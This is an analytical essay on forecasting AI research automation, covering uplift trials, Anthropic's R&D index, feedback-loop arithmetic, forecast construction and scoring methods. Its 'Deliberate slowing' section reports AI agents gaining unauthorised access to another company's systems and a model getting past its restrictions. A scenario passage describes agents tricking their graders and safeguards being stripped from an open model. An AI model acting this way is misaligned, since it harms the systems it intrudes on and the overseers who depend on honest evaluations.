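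The critics' case would be much stronger if a model trained with ten times the compute of its predecessor gained only a few ECI points, and much weaker if a model spent some months in an unfamiliar company and improved as much as a new employee does. The Automated Coder could arrive without either result, so LeCun could be right about human-level intelligence even if AI took over software engineering next year.

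### How much AI speeds up programmers

In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the trial only just showed that AI slowed them down. It is now useful mainly as a warning that people can misjudge their own speed.

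A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and that new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were citing the 18% as an established result, though METR had not claimed it was one.

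METR considers the data unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting a task that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true uplift was higher. This kind of trial will get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer programmers will agree to work without it.

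METR therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they produced with AI rather than how much time it saved (METR, 2026). Someone might use AI to build a display of their data in an hour instead of days, but that adds little value if they would never have bothered to build it by hand. The median answer was that AI multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, though METR's *Featured Research* notes that there are reasons to doubt a figure that large.

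### Experiments, review and judgement

Faster programming speeds up AI research only until something else runs short. Suppose a team has enough chips for 20 experiments a week and AI lets it write the code for 100. The team can still run only 20, so the benefit depends on whether it chooses better ones. Economists would call code and computing power complements here. If clever programming could replace some of the experiments, they would be partly substitutes, and AI would help much more. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure which case is closer to the truth.

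Human review of code is a second limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, the company found that people could not check it fast enough.

AI models are getting better at judging what to try in research, at least by Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. However, picking the better of several next steps is easier than finding a direction worth months of work.

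AI models did less well in a test by METR based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had already made 82 improvements that together cut the training time by a factor of 33. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It gave six AI models the optimized program and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

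*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach. The harvest jumps when the robot arrives, but people still have to pick the apples that are too high for it. A taller robot brings another jump. If AI research works this way, progress will speed up after each new model and then slow, and a forecaster who measures it just after a release will overestimate future progress.

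### What Anthropic's index measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

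Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) lists two problems the company acknowledged, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to rate AI's work. The index also counts tasks without showing which ones limit the pace of research. Claude could lead 80% of the work while Anthropic still waited for people to do the rest.

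This may be why AI's effect on Anthropic's overall pace looks smaller. In its August risk report, the company considered that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's November study does not contradict this, because the AI Futures Project converts the study's results into a factor of 1.7 for AI's own contribution.

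OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion as the index. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over a working year, that would be about $150,000. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of a company's research budget spent on capital, such as computing power, rather than people. A steady rise would show that AI was replacing labour and not just adding to it. Companies would first have to publish the figures, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

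### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. The strength of the loop between better algorithms and more capable AI is the product of its three links:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per gain in efficiency).

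If the product is above 1, each round is faster than the last, but if it is below 1, the rounds slow down unless people add more staff or chips.

Two of the links can be estimated. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by another 1%, so a whole point has to raise it by about 15%.

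To estimate the remaining link, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

The 9% is probably too high. Staff tend to overestimate their uplift, and they are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort, quadrupling what they get done multiplies the total by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The loop would then have to become about five times stronger, which is close to Naam's estimate.

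But the threshold might be too high as well. The paper assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates it lists is tenfold. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% average would exceed. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the latest return would be about 19% per point. The calculation is therefore too imprecise to show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the estimates a first draft and say that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming.

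Progress can speed up even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because companies are still adding chips and staff. A weak loop matters most if chips or staff run short, because AI's own contribution would not make up for the shortage. The loop could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. For example, if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed, however good AI becomes.

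The clearest sign that AI had passed the research bottleneck would be a company whose models kept improving at the same rate or faster for a year while its staff and computing power stayed level. Leading developers are unlikely to run that experiment on purpose, so a practical substitute is to compare, at each release, how much research the same team completes with the new model and with the old one.

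### Deliberate slowing

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. In September it paused the training of its most capable models after another incident, in which a model got past its restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, and that OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks later. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

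Anthropic also had incidents, and in August it said it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside partners and stopped using some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

These measures have probably delayed OpenAI's training by about a month, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast date for the Automated Coder. Shelving the release may have delayed the company even less, since it can keep using the model internally. But it loses revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow the growth that pays for more computing power. Training without internet access might also make it harder to teach agents tasks that depend on the web.

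More pauses are likely. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

A long pause would need several companies to stop together. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped alone, the only result would be a different leader. In July, Clark published a statement whose signatories warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the industry. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed with him. Their companies have since committed to letting outside evaluators work inside them, which would help verify a slowdown but would not cause one.

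Regulation has barely delayed AI development so far. In July the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. Six technology companies signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September, but it is voluntary. None of these measures requires a developer to get permission before training a model. A law requiring such permission, or an agreement between the United States and China with a way to check compliance, would be the clearest sign that politics had become a real limit. The American government could also change its position quickly. It had taken a hands-off approach before Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues cite its reaction to that model as a reason to take political barriers more seriously.

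### Hurdles that fell quickly

Several hurdles that once looked formidable lasted only a year or two. In 2024, AI reproduced the results of published research papers only about 20% of the time on a test called CORE-Bench. According to Anthropic, the best systems had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that AI systems now get near-maximum scores within months on tests that were meant to be hard for years.

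Nearly all the hurdles overcome this way were scores on a test. Developers can train a model on similar tasks once they know what the test measures, so any hurdle defined by a score is unlikely to last long. The difficulty the test was meant to capture may last longer. For example, reproducing a paper from its own code and data is a useful skill, but it is a small part of what it takes to decide what to study next.

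Electricity, memory and international agreements are much less likely to change that quickly. Power stations have to be physically built, and negotiators may take years to agree on a treaty even if a computer could draft it in a minute. These hurdles are also easier to monitor, because companies need permits, equipment and contracts long before a data centre opens.

Removing one hurdle often reveals another. Few forecasters in 2024 would have listed the time it takes people to read code among the main limits on AI research, but two years later it was one of the main limits at Anthropic. A list drawn up in December 2026 probably gives too much weight to weaknesses that developers can already measure and leaves out whatever will slow research once people no longer have to read the code.

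## Combining stages and hurdles into one forecast

To turn a list of hurdles into a forecast of when a stage will arrive, people multiply the chances of passing each hurdle, add up the delays the hurdles might cause, or write several scenarios in which different hurdles matter.

### Multiplying the chances

If a stage arrives only when A, B and C have all happened, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

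The second factor is the chance of B once A has happened, which may be quite different from the chance of B as things stand today.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this formula in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They used the contest's definition of AGI, which is AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". They call this transformative AGI and set the cost at $25 for an hour of one person's work. Some of these tasks are manual, so the AI also needs robots. The definition excludes a superhuman AI that is too expensive for most jobs and a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

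The table gives their ten steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | Events up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Encouraging, but nobody has shown that present methods are enough |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Fast for code and mathematics, slow for driving |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Close to this already for some desk work |
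| Companies make cheap, capable robots | 60% | Still open |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Growing very fast so far |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | No law has stopped a developer from training a model |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% | Short pauses after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | No war has cut off the supply of chips |
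| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | None has |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | None has |

The first five steps multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to 38%, so the overall chance is 0.4%. The estimates for later dates are much higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance by 2100 at 41%, and Sanders loosely guessed 3% by 2053.

The estimate for cost now looks most clearly too low. It rested on a guess that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second. One commenter objected that if the guess were right, matching the visual part of the brain should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already equalled people on many visual tasks. In late summer 2026, the median OpenAI researcher spent about $600 a day on coding agents, and the company's agents did about three workdays of effort for each human workday.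 If both figures applied to the same person, and a workday is eight hours, the agents would cost about $25 an hour. This check is rough because the figures come from different measurements and research coding is one of the things AI does best.

The low estimate for learning has held up better. An AI can play millions of simulated games overnight, but Sanders could not see how it would become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children. He also pointed to self-driving cars, which learn to drive more slowly than teenagers do. When the paper came out, he regularly rode in Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco, and he thought such taxis were fairly likely to be common across the United States by 2030. Cruise lost its permits within months, and Waymo had reached only six metropolitan areas by early 2026.

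The last five steps have become slightly more likely simply because three and a half years have passed without a disaster. For example, if the risk of a war that derails AI development is the same every year, the chance of avoiding one until 2043 has risen from 70% to about 75%.

Even raising the probabilities of both the cost step and the chip step to 80% gives a total of only 3.5%. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from the number of steps.

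### The multiple-stage fallacy

If a forecast depends on ten steps and each has a 60% chance, the chance of all ten happening is 0.6%. At 80% each it is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Hardly anyone can tell whether a step fifteen years away has an 80% or a 90% chance, but using 90% for every step instead of 80% more than triples the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that the mistake is persuasive because people find middling probabilities reasonable, so they accept a slightly low number at every step and don't notice how much the errors compound.

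Multiplying the chances of individual steps is even more misleading when the steps depend on a common cause. Suppose AI research has a 50% chance of being easy, which would give each of ten steps a 95% chance of success, and a 50% chance of being hard, which would give each a 25% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 60% chance. Multiplying those ten chances gives 0.6%, but the real chance that all ten steps succeed is 30%, because early successes would be strong evidence that research is easy. After one success, the next step has an 80% chance, and after nine successes, the tenth has almost a 95% chance.

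A forecaster can in principle estimate each step given the earlier ones, but it is hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and people tend to imagine one too much like the present. Critics found examples of this in the paper. Much of its estimated risk from war came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. But the war step assumes that chip production has already grown massively, and by then much more of it might be elsewhere. Sanders agreed that the paper had perhaps relied too much on where factories are today.

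Multiplying also leaves out other routes to the same result. One commenter noticed that the paper had five steps for events that could derail progress and none for events that could speed it up. As examples of the latter, he suggested an international race, a huge investment boom, and an expensive superhuman AI that makes the missing discoveries. If each had a 5% chance of putting transformative AGI back on course for 2043, the overall probability would be about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%, roughly eight times the published figure.

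Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected the general objection. They replied that their probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that they would otherwise have put the growth of chip production far below 46%. They had also worded the steps broadly to cover many technologies, and they asked critics to supply better numbers. Sanders responded to the suggestion about events that speed up progress by saying that they had not given those events any probability, and that it was "very reasonable" to give them one.

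That concession is enough to reject the 0.4%, since the missing events could easily matter more than everything in the table. But it doesn't show that transformative AGI by 2043 is likely. The definition is very demanding. A forecaster who dropped the requirements for cheap operation and robots but kept the other eight numbers would get 4%. An Automated Coder needs no robots and only has to be worth its cost to one company, so the paper has little bearing on when it will arrive.

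The formula is correct, and it works well when people can measure each step. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, because they know how many get from each page to the next. For a new technology, it is safer to use few steps and also to estimate the final probability directly. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason may reveal a missing route or a step the forecaster counted twice.

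Forecasters can just as easily overestimate the chance of reaching a stage by treating the routes to it as independent. If ten routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Routes that share an obstacle are likely to fail together, so the true figure could be much lower.

### Treating hurdles as delays

Most hurdles slow AI down without stopping it. Sanders estimated that losing TSMC would delay AI by "a handful of years" while other factories took over. A three-year delay would make AGI miss a 2043 deadline if it would otherwise have arrived in 2042, but not if it would have arrived in 2035. A forecast that treats each hurdle as a step AI either passes or fails leaves out this difference.

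A forecaster can instead start from a date that assumes no new hurdles and add the possible delays. The earlier trend calculation put the Automated Coder 37 months after May 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, there is a 30% chance of a supply shortage that adds 12 months and an independent 20% chance of a pause that adds 6 months.

| What happens | Probability | Months from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
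| Neither | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 37 | June 2029 |
| Pause only | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | 43 | December 2029 |
| Shortage only | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 49 | June 2030 |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 55 | December 2030 |

The mean delay is 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 6, or 4.8 months, which gives an average wait of about 42 months. But the stage doesn't arrive at 42 months in any of the four cases, so reporting the whole table is more useful. The chance of arrival is 56% within 40 months, 70% (56% + 14%) within 44 months and 94% within 50 months, so how much the two hurdles matter depends on the deadline.

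The two delays might not be independent. A crisis over Taiwan could cut off chips and also persuade governments to halt training. If a pause happened only during a shortage, the mean delay would still be 4.8 months, but the chance of both delays would rise from 6% to 20%. But the two delays could also overlap and total less than 18 months, because a company waiting for chips loses less by pausing.

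The table should leave out hurdles that already affected the trend. Developers were short of chips and electricity while METR was collecting its measurements, so the four-month doubling time already includes any slowdown those shortages caused. Only a worse shortage would add a delay. The table should also include events that would save time. A 20% chance that better AI research tools save nine months would reduce the mean delay from 4.8 months to 3.

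The starting figure is also uncertain, and this can matter more than the hurdles. If doubling times of three, four and five months are equally likely, the wait without delays is about 28, 37 or 47 months. With the same two delays, the chance of arrival within 44 months then drops from 70% to 55%. When there are more hurdles or possible trends, it is easier to have a computer draw random values thousands of times and count how often the stage arrives by each date.

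Multiplication is still the right method for a hurdle that would block the stage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that present methods cannot produce an Automated Coder and that nobody finds better ones for decades. The 55% then becomes 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%.

### Sets of scenarios

Policymakers also need to know things that can't be expressed as a probability, such as how governments and companies would react when AI reaches a stage and what would happen next. *The future of AI*, completed by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in April 2025, explores this through five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete.

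In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data and AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them. American investment dries up by late 2026, while smaller models become efficient enough to run on phones. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people slowly make good use of the tools they already have. In the other, it succeeds, and a rival called OmniAI soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download. By December a group of researchers has removed that model's safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions to attack businesses and local governments.

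An official could use the two endings to test a policy of running public services on downloadable models. In the first, the policy saves money and keeps sensitive data at home. In the second, demand for such models is one reason governments don't restrict them until it is too late. Better defences against hacking would help in both, so they would be worth paying for even if nobody agreed which ending was more likely.

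The share of the ten endings that contain a disaster doesn't measure the chance of one, because the endings aren't necessarily equally likely. CFG began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine, including whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as true or false gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types.

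The team left out some combinations for reasons other than probability. It excluded futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China before AI can automate research. That judgement is open to question, since governments sometimes race to build a technology they only expect to be powerful.

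CFG therefore describes the scenarios as not predictive. But its summary says that futures without disruption are unlikely, which is a prediction. CFG argues that wide use of existing AI would be enough to change how people work. That may well be true, but the scenarios are not evidence for it, because the team chose them.

Readers are also likely to overestimate the probability of a detailed scenario. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier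 to imagine.

The second ending of "Plateau" has the same effect. Progress has to stall, one training run has to revive it, a rival has to release an equally good model within months, and someone has to remove the safeguards. If those events had chances of 30%, 30%, 30% and 50%, each given the ones before, the whole sequence would have a chance of just over 1%. In a story, each event seems to follow naturally from the last, so a long chain of events can look more likely than it is. A forecaster who multiplies the chances can make the opposite mistake and estimate too low a probability for the whole chain.

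To combine scenarios with probabilities, a forecaster can sort possible futures into a few broad groups that cover every possibility and do not overlap. CFG's two main distinctions, between fast and gradual progress and between one dominant developer and many, would give four groups. The forecaster would give the groups probabilities that add up to 100%, and use a detailed story only as an example of what might happen within a group.

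### What a finished forecast should report

A finished forecast includes a definition and a probability distribution for each stage, the forecast's conditions, and the observations that would change it. The example below uses the invented figures from the delay calculation, including the three possible doubling times and the 10% chance that present methods fail.

| Part | Example for the Automated Coder |
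|---|---|
| Stage | An AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Sign that it has arrived | A model's 80% time horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
| Distribution | 17% by the end of 2028, 49% by the end of 2029, 81% by the end of 2030, 19% later or never |
| Conditions | The forecast allows for one shortage and one pause, and assumes no major war and no permanent ban |

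The sign is separate from the stage because an AI could reach a 2,000-hour horizon on test tasks and still be unable to replace a company's engineers. If that happened, the forecaster would have been right about the trend and wrong about what the stage requires. Unlike the AI Futures Project's forecasts, this one allows for a deliberate pause.

Sanders gave a good example of naming observations in advance. If self-driving taxis still struggled in crowded car parks by 2030, he would lower his forecast for AGI. If they were common across the United States but rare elsewhere, he would leave it unchanged. If they could quickly learn the roads and rules of new countries, he would raise it a lot. He did not give numbers for these changes, so readers could not check later whether he had changed his forecast by the right amount.

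With an explicit model, a forecaster can calculate the change beforehand.

| New evidence | Chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Tests rule out a doubling time as short as three months | 32% |
| Tests rule out a doubling time as long as five months | 74% |
| The 12-month supply shortage begins | 24% |
| New factories and power stations rule the shortage out | 60% |

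METR's November study of Anthropic would probably move the forecast toward the 74%, though it did not measure time horizons directly. The forecaster would have to decide how far to move it and publish the new number with the reason for it.

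## Scoring a forecast as events come in

After a forecaster publishes a probability such as 49%, others can check it against events. Scoring the forecast takes one line of arithmetic if the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a company will reach a given revenue by a certain date. A forecast of a path whose main stage may be years away is much harder to score.

### Scores for yes-or-no questions

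The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores, and people usually average them over many questions.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
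|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

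The log score penalizes confident wrong forecasts much more heavily than the Brier score does. If transformative AGI arrives by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast of 0.4% will get a Brier score of 0.99, while a forecast of 4% would have got 0.92. Their log scores would be 5.5 and 3.2, so the log score is better for judging claims that something is almost impossible. Its drawback is that a single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% gets an infinite score, which makes the average infinite too.

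A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 70% chance will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time.

Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 30% chance is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but has not helped anyone tell which events were more likely. A second forecaster gave 30 of the events a 90% chance, and 27 of them happened. The same forecaster gave the other 70 a 4% chance, and three of them happened. The second forecaster is about as well calibrated as the first but has a better Brier score, 0.06.

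Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so forecasters need to compare them with a simple baseline. If a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.15 and the baseline's is 0.20, the forecaster has reduced the error by a quarter. In AI the usual baseline is that the trend continues, but different trends can be fitted to the same data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had sped up, including the ECI and METR's 50% time horizons. Any optimist could easily have beaten a straight-line baseline fitted before the acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that even his own "continuation of trend" figures had been too slow. The forecaster should therefore choose the baseline's curve and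 data on the day of the forecast.

### What to score before the stage arrives

The example forecast in the previous section gave an Automated Coder a 49% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. Unless it arrives sooner, nobody can score that probability until 2030. The Brier score will then be 0.26 if the stage has arrived and 0.24 if it hasn't, so readers will learn almost nothing from it about the forecaster's skill. The probabilities for 2028 and 2030 add less information than they seem to, because all three depend on the date of one event. If a forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown and one happens, nobody can ever score it.

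The early stages and events in a forecast can be checked before the later ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project checked whether the merger of Chinese AI research that *AI 2027* places in mid-2026 had happened. It wrote that it would probably have heard if it had, and counted that part of the story as more of a miss.

A forecaster can also compare the values predicted for a trend with the actual ones. *AI 2027* puts the leading company's annualized revenue at $55 billion and its valuation at $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. One trajectory that matches the scenario's speed reaches an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by then. Anyone can look up a valuation, but a 120-hour horizon is far beyond what METR can measure reliably.

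A forecast can get the order of the stages wrong even if its dates look good. *AI 2027* puts full automation of coding before human-level research taste. Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The group had not published them by August, and checkable tasks may be the easiest kind for AI. But if AI gained good research taste while companies still depended on their engineers, the scenario's order would be wrong, and so would any date calculated by assuming coding comes first.

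### The pace-of-progress method

To score a forecast while events are still unfolding, the AI Futures Project writes a detailed scenario, later checks how fast real events are following it, and then adjusts its forecast to match. The method doesn't apply if events have gone in a different direction altogether.

The pace of progress is the speed of real events divided by the speed in the scenario. If a measure takes six months to reach some value in the scenario and nine in reality, its pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

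The AI Futures Project published the first full grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. It estimated that overall progress on the quantitative measures through the end of 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
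| 80% time horizon | The path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times that pace | On pace |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October | Behind |
| Uplift in AI software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Reached the scenario's starting level around the end of 2025 | Behind |
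| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The result for computing power is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The group has not published a new overall grade since, but in its November update Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right.

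The group turns a pace into a date by dividing the time a stage took in the scenario by the pace. It counts 21 months from April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, to January 2027, when the scenario's takeoff begins.

| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | January 2027 |
| 0.9 | 23 | March 2027 |
| 0.75 | 28 | August 2027 |
| 0.65 | 32 | December 2027 |
| 0.6 | 35 | March 2028 |

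The table applies to the start of the takeoff. At a pace of 0.65, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo saw an "interesting convergence" between these dates and his other methods, which pointed to around mid-2028. The match is weaker than he suggests. A pace of 75% gives a date about a year before mid-2028, and the pace that comes closest, 60%, is below the group's range of 70% to 90%. The grading also shares two inputs, revenue and uplift, with his other methods. He gave the result little weight, moving his forecast for the Automated Coder forward by one month.

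### How much the percentage depends on the method

The 65% comes from grouping the predictions into categories and then averaging the categories, which gives results of 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These two figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace.

Averaging by category can give a different pace than averaging by prediction. In an invented example, seven predictions about computing power have a pace of 1, and eight others, split evenly among four more categories, have a pace of 0.5. The average of all fifteen predictions is 0.73, but the average of the five categories is 0.6.

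The AI Futures Project prefers categories because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can measure AI's abilities directly. The choice is reasonable, and in February it made the group's own scenario look worse. But choosing a method after seeing the results leaves room for bias, and the choice between 65% and 84% moves the date by about seven months.

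The method also handles errors in the starting value badly. Suppose a scenario begins with an uplift of 1.2, but real uplift is 1.1 at first and reaches 1.2 nine months later. The gain from AI has doubled, yet the method gives a pace of zero because real uplift has only just reached the scenario's starting value. Something like this happened to the prediction about uplift. The AI Futures Project told a reader that METR's first trial with developers came out after *AI 2027*, and that the group had overestimated uplift in early 2025. It said this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade does make uplift's growth look slower than it was, but a lower starting point is still a reason to expect the Automated Coder later.

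A pace below 100% also doesn't necessarily mean the forecast failed, because the scenario was faster than its writers expected. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them said *AI 2027* was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would be slower. If the superhuman coder arrived in the middle of 2030, Lifland's median year, instead of March 2027, the steady pace would be about 37%, so 65% was faster than his median implied. That median is a better basis for scoring his forecast than the dates in the story.

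The most doubtful assumption is that the early pace will last. At 65% of the scenario's speed, events in the nine months to the end of 2025 had covered about six months of the scenario, leaving about 15 before the takeoff. The takeoff would begin in April 2027 if events then sped up to match the scenario's pace, or in July 2028 if they slowed to half of it. After adjusting for the slower growth expected in computing power and the number of researchers, the February grading put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

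So far the pace appears to have risen. If the estimates of 65% for 2025 and 75% for the whole period up to August 2026 are both right, events in the 2026 part of that period moved at about 87% of the scenario's speed. Some of that increase may have come from the group changing which predictions it counted. Zvi Mowshowitz warns that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can greatly shift the predicted dates.

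The November result shows that a single measure can mislead. Being five months ahead of the scenario would put reality at the scenario's April 2027, a month after its superhuman coder arrives. But no company had announced such a coder by November 2026. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI can speed up research this much before it can do all the coding. In either case, forecasters can't tell when the coding stage is reached from AI-driven acceleration alone.

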